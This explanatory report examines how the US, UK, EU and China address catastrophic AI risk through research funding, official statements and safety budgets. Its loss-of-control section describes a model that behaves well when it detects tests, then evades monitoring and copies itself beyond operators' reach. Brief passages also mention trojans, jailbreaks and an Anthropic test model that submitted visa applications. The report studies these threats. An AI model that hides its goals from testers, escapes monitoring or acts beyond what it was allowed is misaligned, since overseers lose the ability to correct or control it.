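# Government attitudes to catastrophic risk in publicly funded AI research

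## What counts as publicly funded AI research, and what would taking catastrophic risk seriously involve?

Publicly funded AI research is research on artificial intelligence that a state pays for through grants, national laboratories, defence contracts or public computing. US agencies helped pay for the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and rule-based systems for medical diagnosis in the 1970s, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a short analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More recently, some governments have begun to treat advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, they commissioned a standing scientific report on its risks, but they have continued to pay for research that makes AI more capable.

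### Four channels of public money

Grants are the most familiar channel. A researcher, usually at a university, proposes a project, reviewers judge it, and an agency pays for the ones it chooses. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of US basic science outside medicine, evaluated about 38,000 proposals from universities and colleges in fiscal year 2025 and funded about 7,500 of them, by the count in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). (The US fiscal year starts in October and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends.)

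National laboratories are government-owned research sites with permanent staff and very large machines. The best-known ones belong to the US Department of Energy. GovExec (2026), a trade publication for federal managers, reported that the White House requested $1.2 billion for AI across the department for fiscal 2027, part of it to support seven AI supercomputers.

Under a defence contract, the military decides what it wants and buys it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts US federal AI contracts and similar agreements at $810 million in 2024, with the Department of Defense accounting for 74% of that. The contractor with the largest total since 2013 was ECS, a firm based in Virginia.

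Governments also fund AI research by providing computing power, which outsiders tend to overlook. Training a large model takes more processors than a university can afford, so the state buys or rents the machines and lets researchers apply for time on them. The American program, the National AI Research Resource, got $30 million for its pilot in the 2026 spending agreement, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. Europe has a larger shared program, EuroHPC. Stanford HAI credits it with much of the growth in state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia, from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

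### From request to award

Interpreting a budget figure requires knowing which stage of the budget process it comes from. In the United States, the cycle for fiscal 2027 began in September 2025, when the White House (2025) sent agencies a memo on research priorities that opened with leadership in AI and quantum technology. Agencies then drafted their requests, the White House budget office revised them, and the president sent the result to Congress in April 2026. House and Senate committees each write their own bill, the two chambers reconcile them, and the president signs the outcome. This last step creates an appropriation, which is money that a legislature has voted rather than money someone has requested or announced.

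The figures at these stages can be far apart, as they are for NSF. The agency's budget document gives the president's request and the authorisation, a ceiling that Congress set in a 2022 law without appropriating the money. *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social scientists, gives the 2026 appropriation and the House figure. The Senate figure comes from *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the draft bill.

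| NSF budget figure | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 8.75 |
| Authorisation for fiscal 2027 | 18.92 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 (annual funding only) | 3.96 |
| House bill for fiscal 2027 | 7.00 |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | 8.8 |

A budget request is good evidence of what a president wants, but it doesn't reliably predict what the country will spend. The president proposed to cut the National Science Foundation by 55%, while Senate appropriators proposed to leave its funding roughly unchanged. Much the same had happened a year earlier, when the Senate committee's bill for 2026 was $5.1 billion above the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. In January 2026 the House passed a bipartisan deal that rejected the deep cuts, as Zhang (2026) reported for the American Institute of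 Physics.

After Congress appropriates money, the executive branch reviews how each agency plans to spend it, and the agency must still choose projects before making awards. In July 2026 members of Congress questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in stalled NSF grants and large gaps between planned and actual spending for the year. Kratsios was not aware of the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

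### Catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of many thousands to billions of deaths, or of permanent loss of human control over events. This excludes most current problems with AI, such as fraud, biased decisions and fake images, which do real damage but on a smaller scale.

Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do great harm. For example, a model could give expert help to someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen but lacks the skill to make it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the Bletchley summit, notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices of this kind. This is weaker than a finding that the models do help.

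Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and cannot be corrected. In this scenario, a developer trains a system to carry out long tasks on its own, but the training produces a goal slightly different from the intended one. The system behaves well whenever it detects a test, so the developer sees good results and gives it wide access to computers. It then pursues the unintended goal, evades monitoring and copies itself to machines that its operators cannot reach. There is direct evidence that models can detect tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The final step, in which nobody can undo the damage, remains a projection.

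The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters for judging governments because the remedies differ. Keeping dangerous models away from hostile users helps prevent misuse, but it does not help when a model's rightful owner cannot control it. A government can therefore take bioweapons and cyberattacks very seriously and have no view on loss of control.

### Capability research, safety research and AI for science

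Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to make them reliable, understandable, correctable and hard to misuse. A third kind of research uses AI to produce results in other sciences, for instance by choosing the next experiment in a chemistry laboratory.

In practice these categories overlap, as in work on steerability. Suppose a grant pays for a method that makes a model follow instructions more exactly. This is safety research because operators can now correct the model more easily, which lowers loss-of-control risk. But the method also makes the model a better product and more obedient to people who give it harmful instructions. Whether the grant made the world safer depends on who uses the method and what other safeguards against misuse exist.

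Official accounts do not show how much AI funding goes to safety, so anyone who wants that figure has to estimate it by other means. NITRD (2026), the office that coordinates federal computing research, reports spending under a single heading, artificial intelligence. The heading covers both learning, planning and reasoning and "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", with no separate sum for either group. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.)

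Science programmes have the same ambiguity. NSF plans to support the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up science with AI, partly by paying for extremely large data sets designed for next-generation AI systems. Biologists or physicists may be the first to use them, but developers also need data of that kind to train more capable models.

### How much leverage the money buys

Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in US federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 14 times that total and nearly fifty times the public figure for 2024, which was about $5.9 billion.

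The private and public totals measure slightly different things, but none of the adjustments below comes close to closing the gap between them. Private investment pays for sales teams and products as well as research. The public total includes contracts from the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which are probably buying AI more than studying it. NITRD's tables cover only research and development, and adding their main AI heading to AI work under other headings gives about $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. Without the Pentagon's part, the 2025 figure is $3.3 billion, which is also the number CSIS gives for non-defence AI research. In 2021 a national commission recommended $16 billion for 2025. European spending is harder to compare because there are no systematic data on grants and many contract records show a maximum value rather than the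 amount spent.

It follows that the US government cannot set the pace of AI by raising or cutting its research budget, and that safety conditions on public money affect only those who need the money. A university group that loses a grant may have to close a project, but a company with billions in private backing can turn down the grant and avoid its conditions. The research budget gives governments little influence over such a company, though they can also use legislation, export controls and their purchasing power.

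Still, a budget share of a few per cent probably understates the government's influence. CSIS argues that public and private research are complements, because the state pays for early ideas whose benefits no single firm can capture, and firms then build on them. For the same reason, it expects firms to spend too little on areas such as interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. If that is right, a modest public sum could fund a good part of the work in a neglected area of safety. But public money that attracts private money also speeds up capability research by more than the public sum alone would. CSIS bases its argument on history and the general economics of research, and does not estimate the size of the effect in AI.

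### Words, money and conditions as evidence

A government can take a catastrophic risk seriously without halting research, since it could study the danger closely and still conclude that delay would do more harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. There should be some sign that a government weighed these risks in what it says, what it funds, and what conditions it imposes. Officials who understood the risk could describe how the harm would come about, including by loss of control. They would fund work on it that companies neglect, and attach conditions to public money under which a bad test result could change or stop a project.

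Words are the easiest of these to find and to produce. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The money was to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies in a year when total federal research funding was set to fall, so the pledge at least partly relabeled existing budgets. Pledges about safety deserve the same skepticism. Officials may also be more concerned about risk than their words suggest. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presented a request for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI models. The request lists faster innovation and American dominance over foreign competitors as purposes before it mentions testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. An official who cares mainly about the tests would have good reason to write it in that order.

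Spending is harder to fake, but it lags behind officials' views. Gates and Szakal showed that in June 2026 the executive was still reviewing plans for 2026 money while Congress worked on the 2027 budget and the administration started on 2028. NITRD published its account of the 2026 request in May 2026, a year after the request went to Congress. It shows funding for AI research falling by a third, to $2.8 billion, though final spending may differ, according to a footnote. Funding for the priorities that the White House set in September 2025 was still unsettled in mid-November 2026, when McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported the Senate's figures ahead of a funding deadline on 11 December. Developers release several generations of models in that time. A small safety budget may therefore reflect what officials believed two years ago, or a view that companies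 ought to pay.

Conditions bind someone, so they look like the firmest evidence, but they can be revoked. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included reporting requirements for advanced models, and President Trump revoked the order in early 2025. The rules for choosing grants are also unstable. According to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), the White House budget office proposed in 2026 to let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, decide which proposals get federal money, and by late November the block on that change depended on a continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law. A condition that stays in force may still do nothing if no one inspects the work or if the agency never withholds a payment. Checking whether a condition has any effect requires records of inspections, refusals and stopped projects, which are much harder to get than speeches or budget tables.

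## What do governments say about catastrophic risk from AI?

Most official texts on AI both promote the technology and warn about it, so they are easy to quote selectively. It helps to check whether each one names a catastrophe, includes loss of control as well as misuse, gives a probability, and requires anyone to act. Nearly all of these texts mention misuse. Several governments have also described loss of control, but rarely in the documents that direct research funding. None of the governments compared here has published a numerical probability of an AI catastrophe.

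### American strategy and research priorities

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", which it compares to the space race. Risk comes up in the last of the introduction's three general principles, after workers' interests and freedom from ideological bias. This principle calls for "constant vigilance" against misuse and theft, and for monitoring of "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but gives no example of an emerging risk. The plan is more specific about misuse, with separate sections on biosecurity and on testing frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) for national security risks.

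A short section of the White House's AI Action Plan, on interpretability and control, comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", a line quoted in Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025). The White House's practical concern is that an unpredictable model is hard to use in defence or other work where lives are at stake. Insurance Journal objects that the plan ignores artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at most mental work, and that such systems will be even harder to understand. The plan does omit them, but its proposed remedy is much the same as what someone worried about loss of control would want. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, the plan directs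 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and NSF.

Two months later, some of this appeared in the research priorities memo for fiscal 2027. The White House told agencies to emphasise "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", along with robustness to attack and better ways of measuring reliability. The phrase appears in a list that starts with new AI architectures and high-performance techniques, and the surrounding text does not explain what an uncontrollable system might do.

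In the memo's passage on biology, the White House wrote of threats "whether intentional, accidental, or of natural origin" and told agencies to ensure that funded projects "unequivocally follow biosafety and biosecurity standards". The paragraph on AI has no such instruction. The memo also mentions AI in its passage on national preparedness, near cyberattacks, power grid failures and severe space weather, but only as a tool for improving resilience.

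The line about controllability was gone by the following summer, when Kratsios and Vought (2026) set the priorities for fiscal 2028 on behalf of the White House science and budget offices in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*. They treat AI mainly as a tool for science, through the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They want AI to run large experiments autonomously, from forming a hypothesis to revising it after seeing the results, and they don't mention any way this could go wrong. They cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models of national effort. They also tell agencies to weigh any gain in oversight from new grant requirements against the burden on researchers.

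One missing phrase is weak evidence of a change of mind. The 2028 memo contains much less about AI as a research subject in its own right, and Kratsios and Vought say that the Genesis Mission avoids "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". An official could reasonably think that AI companies will pay for controllability themselves. But Kratsios and Vought also tell agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to do alone, and CSIS puts interpretability in that class. Whatever the reason, agencies planning their 2028 budgets would find no request for AI safety research in the memo.

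### Hacking gets a response

Hacking risks led the White House to change its approach to AI in 2026. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the administration had set out to free AI from government constraints, but by May it was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. It was responding to models that could find security flaws extraordinarily fast, including Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public over safety concerns. Trump planned to sign an executive order that month but called off the event at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June was narrower than the draft.

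The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), treats the risk from AI almost entirely as cyber risk. Officials design a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly states that its section on the scheme cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or permit. The order mentions research money only once, where it gives the budget office 30 days to find out whether any grant programmes could support AI tools that detect software flaws.

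These rules would cover a model that could coach someone through making a pathogen, or one that resisted correction, only if it was also good at hacking. The threshold might still catch some of the more worrying systems, since a model would probably need hacking skill to escape its operators' computers, but the order does not include this reasoning.

In the same month, Trump signed a national security memorandum with stronger language about control. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. It also tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Control here seems to mean that commanders can direct a system and answer for what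 it does. That overlaps with loss-of-control risk but doesn't cover a model that behaves well under inspection and differently afterwards.

### From "hoax" to a task force

In September 2026, Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that controlling the pace of American labs would give China an advantage (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026). On September 29, he hosted AI executives at the White House and published a safety accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

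Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the term's appearance in White House documents, including the title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not imply anything about machines that far outthink people. Nor does its use in the name of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force's declared purpose, in a post that appears in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026), is to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

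The task force's first formal steps went further than the announcement. On 15 October it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day countdown that ends in mid-February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". That last phrase comes closest, of all the wording in these American documents, to treating loss of control as a risk that needs assessment. But it is vague, and could cover a system that nobody can correct or just the question of who is liable when a model does damage.

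There is some reason to expect the broader reading. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders have warned companies not to report incidents late, fix them poorly or avoid blame. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). But Stan also relays a White House account that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Officials have asked scientists about model control, which is more than they did in the research memos, but they have not yet said what they think about it.

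That autumn, Trump called the September accord "morally binding", according to Stan, but he also said that the country would be in a very bad position "if we don't win AI", as Ahmed reported. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the administration's recent policy with its original hands-off approach. It is right that policy has become more cautious, although the new measures still depend heavily on companies' cooperation.

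### Britain, Europe and China

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is still the plainest joint statement by governments on catastrophic risk from AI. In it, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The risks they listed include deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration doesn't estimate the probability of such harm, and it imposes no legal duties.

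British officials had come a little closer to giving a probability the month before. In *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled future systems, but added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. It is unusual for a government document to give both the danger and the reason for doubting it.

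The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of dangers the state prepares for, shows what a firmer estimate could look like. It sorts sudden hazards into bands of likelihood, the lowest being below 0.2%. The 2023 edition put a pandemic between 5% and 25%. It classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, and chronic risks get no band. That choice makes sense for disinformation or lost jobs, but much less for a sudden loss of control.

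In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It went on studying whether humans can keep control of advanced systems, so the new name is better evidence of a retreat from social harms than from concern about catastrophe, although many people read it as the latter.

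By autumn 2026, British ministers were speaking more bluntly about AI risk than their American counterparts. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that frontier labs were a "multiplier of risk". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and hoped to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to shape shared principles. The White House had reportedly urged G20 members to avoid new global rules. A former Anthropic employee had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, had put the risk above 10%. When asked about the former employee's warning, Narayan took the warnings seriously but gave no figure.

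European law has the mildest vocabulary of the four governments, using "systemic risk" rather than "catastrophe". The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term is much broader than catastrophic risk, since a harm can qualify without killing anyone. But the Act's explanatory text mentions weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves, and a 2025 code of practice lists loss of control among four risks that developers who sign it must assess. The Act also imposes the firmest legal duties of the four governments. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious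 incidents.

China's official texts discuss loss of control more explicitly than outsiders tend to expect. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a national standards committee, describes a future in which AI acquires resources on its own, replicates itself and tries to seize control from humans. A second version in 2025 gave more space to preventing this. The framework is not legally binding. In February 2025 the government added AI safety to its national emergency plan, and in April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI carried unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Adding AI safety to the emergency plan is a real administrative step, but it shows little about how Chinese agencies choose research projects.

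### Attempts to ask systematically

Officials choose which risks to raise in speeches and strategies, but the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of threats to civilisation over the next 30 years. The assessment had to estimate likelihood and consequences separately where such estimates were feasible and credible. The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US government, to carry it out. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examines AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

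Analysts can estimate the frequency of natural hazards from a long physical record. AI has no comparable record, and the RAND team put no numerical probability on an AI catastrophe. They treated AI largely as something that could make other threats worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. Their study is the best evidence that part of the US government has considered catastrophic risk from AI. It came out in October 2024, three months before a change of administration, and the strategy documents of 2025 and 2026 do not build on it.

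There is little survey evidence of what officials believe when they are not drafting policy. In *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight, though most Republicans did so only in the second survey. Local officials do not set national research budgets, and these ones answered before the hacking models of 2026, so their views are weak evidence of what a minister or a DARPA programme manager now thinks about loss of control.

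### Is the silence reasonable doubt?

Governments may write so little about catastrophe because they have considered it and are not convinced. Narayan made this case openly. The minister worried about cyberattacks, the spread of tools that raise biological and chemical risks, and models that "go beyond what humans have asked them to do". But Narayan told Ahmed in the interview that getting from these concerns to an existential threat required "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe".

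Someone can find every step towards an AI catastrophe believable and still think the catastrophe very unlikely. Suppose it requires five things to happen in turn: a system acquires a harmful goal, hides it, gets wide access, escapes monitoring, and then defeats every attempt to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3%. If each has a 20% chance, the probability falls to about 0.03%. These figures are only illustrations.

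The weak point of this calculation is the estimate for each later step. A system able to hide its goal from testers is also more likely to escape monitoring, so an official who judges each step in isolation will get an answer that is too low. The calculation also leaves out any other routes to the same outcome. Neither point proves that the risk is large. Reasonable people can disagree about the inputs by a factor of a hundred, which gives a government a decent excuse for not publishing a spurious number.

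Doubt would also explain the timing of American policy. The White House responded to hacking by AI models after they had proved capable of it, and put model control on an official agenda after labs had begun to report incidents. Officials who were waiting for evidence would act this way, but so would officials who had not thought about the matter until it reached the news, and the texts alone don't show which is true. Officials who had considered the risk and doubted it would normally have left some record, such as the British scientists' remark about very low likelihood or an entry in the lowest band of a risk register. The American research memos contain nothing like this. Kratsios and Vought neither accept nor reject the possibility of a catastrophe, and the simplest reading is that they did not regard it as a question for research policy.

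All four governments in the table endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the entries cover what their own institutions have published or commissioned.

| | Names catastrophe? | Names loss of control? | Gives a probability? | What action follows? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes in the 2024 RAND assessment; not in the research memos or the June 2026 order | Indirectly: "controllability", "model control and accountability" | No | Voluntary early access to models that hack well; a risk report from science advisers |
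| United Kingdom | Yes, in 2023 | Yes | In words only: many experts think it very unlikely | AISI tests advanced models |
| European Union | Uses the broader term "systemic risk" | Yes | No | Legal duties on developers of the most capable models |
| China | In substance: AI seizing control from humans | Yes | No | AI safety in the national emergency plan; non-binding framework |

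## How much public AI money goes to safety research?

Estimates of the share of public AI money that goes to safety depend heavily on whether the analyst sorts individual grants by purpose, adds up the programmes with safety in their name, or counts research papers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, the most detailed attempt to measure this share for a single agency, puts it at 10–15% for NSF around 2022 by sorting grants and about 2.5% by adding up named programmes.

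### Five hundred grants

The Federation's analysts searched the award database of NSF's computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI research. They used broad keywords such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and found about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. Many had little to do with AI. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts of all 500, and threw out the irrelevant ones. They labeled each remaining grant with a primary purpose and, where it seemed right, a second or third.

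The possible purposes included improving AI's capabilities, applying existing AI to another field, and four kinds of work that the analysts grouped as "trustworthy AI":

- Robustness and safety, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, got about 6% of the AI money.
- Interpretability got about 2%.
- Fairness got about 2%.
- Privacy rose from less than 1% in 2018 to roughly 5–6% in 2022, for reasons the analysts could not establish.

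Together the four got 10–15% in a typical year. Including grants with trustworthiness as a secondary aim raised the figure to about 18% over the whole period. The total showed no clear trend, although federal strategy documents increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI over roughly the same years.

These numbers are rough. A 2% share in a sample of at most 100 grants could come from a couple of awards, so the yearly figures for small categories are mostly noise. The analysts also had only titles and abstracts, and they describe many of their decisions as judgement calls. Applicants write abstracts to win money, so some probably mention trustworthiness because they expect reviewers to like it.

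A bigger problem with using the study to judge attitudes to catastrophe is that it includes fairness and privacy research, which is worthwhile but falls outside safety research as defined here. Excluding it leaves about 8% for robustness and interpretability, and a lot of that work has no obvious link to catastrophic risk. The analysts' example of a robustness grant is a project to stop an image-recognition model from learning spurious patterns. Such work might eventually help with controlling advanced systems, but nobody has estimated how much of the 8% would. The sample is also out of date, since it ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

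### A named programme that closed

The Federation's lower figure comes from comparing about $20 million a year for programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI with nearly $800 million a year for all NSF research on AI. This method requires less judgement, but it misses any safety project funded by a general programme. It also depends on how officials label programmes.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, opened in 2023, was the named programme closest to the concerns of people worried about catastrophe. Applicants had to propose ways to establish that a learning system would stay safe, including in conditions its designers had not foreseen, and a good record in ordinary tests was not enough. The call offered $20 million, and NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards that October. Part of the money was private, because NSF funded the programme jointly with the Good Ventures foundation and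 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

NSF has since archived the call. Researchers can still propose the same work to its general AI programmes, so the closure doesn't prove that the agency stopped paying for it. But they now compete with every other kind of AI project, and for less money. The president requested $655.2 million for NSF's AI research in fiscal 2027, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing on the science budget. Under that request, NSF expects the share of proposals that win funding to fall from 18% to 7%.

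The House's proposed 20% cut to NSF could reduce funding for safety research. If 8% of an $800 million NSF AI budget still goes to robustness and interpretability, that work receives $64 million. A cut spread evenly would remove about $13 million of this, more than Congress gave CAISI for all of 2026.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest new American commitment is to using AI in science. Trump's executive order of November 2025 directed the Department of Energy to build a platform linking the government's supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes their contributions as awards, funding opportunities, data sets and research facilities, so the more than $5 billion is not all cash.

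The Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The largest award was $60 million for Prometheus, a three-year project to use AI in designing, licensing, building and running nuclear reactors, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The project team raised more than $200 million from industry as its share of the cost.

The White House listed 18 challenges for the mission. They include childhood cancer, the power grid, quantum computers, new materials, faster design of nuclear weapon components, and laboratories in which AI and robots run experiments by themselves. None of the 18 is about making AI systems easier to understand or correct. One would use AI to detect biological threats early and trace their source, which could limit the damage if someone used a model to help make a pathogen but would not address loss of control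 over AI.

Some of the 278 projects may include safety work that a list of headline goals wouldn't show. For example, a team that lets AI run a chemistry laboratory has to stop it from mixing the wrong chemicals, and could learn something useful about controlling AI. But the organisers of the mission, which has more than $5 billion, didn't make AI safety one of its 18 priorities.

### CAISI's request and what Congress did with it

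CAISI is the clearest American example of public funding for testing advanced AI, but the amounts are small. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of this, "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

According to the House Science Committee, the president's fiscal 2027 request would increase CAISI's funding by $16.053 million, to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them, including the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values". The increase would also support 34 new staff positions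 for AI work.

(Gates and Szakal put the requested total at $28 million. They seem to have counted the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget as CAISI's, including nearly $1 million of general adjustments.)

The request is stronger evidence of concern than its size suggests, because it would expand AI testing while shrinking most of NIST's other work. The president wanted to cut the agency as a whole by more than half, partly by ending one-off projects that Congress had added. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. However, the request mixes several purposes, and there is no way to tell how much of the $27 million would go to catastrophic risk.

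In April, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, also wrote to House appropriators to ask for more funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a sum. They argued that work on interpretability, testing and security would help the country keep its lead in AI. The letter does not mention catastrophe, although several signatories care a great deal about it.

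In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI into law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the president requested for 2027. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

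An authorisation does not itself provide money. House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly below the president's request, which leaves little room to increase CAISI's budget without cutting other laboratories. Stopgap laws generally hold programmes near the previous year's level, so CAISI started fiscal 2027 with roughly its old budget. Negotiations continued after the November elections, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. By early December, Congress had not decided whether to grant the increase.

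### Defence

Defence contracts produce by far the largest figures for federal AI spending, but these figures are the least useful for estimating how much goes to safety research. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts dated from September 2023 to March 2026 that had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which the Department of Defense accounted for $90.7 billion, or 98.9%. Health and Human Services came next with $138 million.

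Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option in a contract. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion, about a thirteenth of the potential value. Much of this money is not for research. A contract to install an AI tool in an army office can have the same AI terms in its description as a contract to develop a new kind of model. Still, the study shows that a ratio using all federal AI contracts would mostly measure military purchasing.

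US defence and intelligence agencies fund some kinds of AI safety research. DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017, and later ones on defending models against deceptive inputs and on attacking the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. IARPA, the equivalent agency for intelligence, has funded ways to detect hidden "trojans", which make a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. Trojans resemble one form of loss of control, in which a system behaves well until some condition is met. Neither agency publishes a single total for such work, and any estimate that leaves out defence will miss some safety research along with a great deal of procurement.

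### Britain

AISI, the UK's testing institute, had a budget of about £66 million in 2025–26, or $88 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. That is nearly nine times the 2026 budget ceiling of its American counterpart, CAISI, although the UK's economy is less than a seventh the size of the US economy.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The fund started with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced grants for 60 projects. Its backers include the Canadian government, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities, so British taxpayers provide only part of the money.

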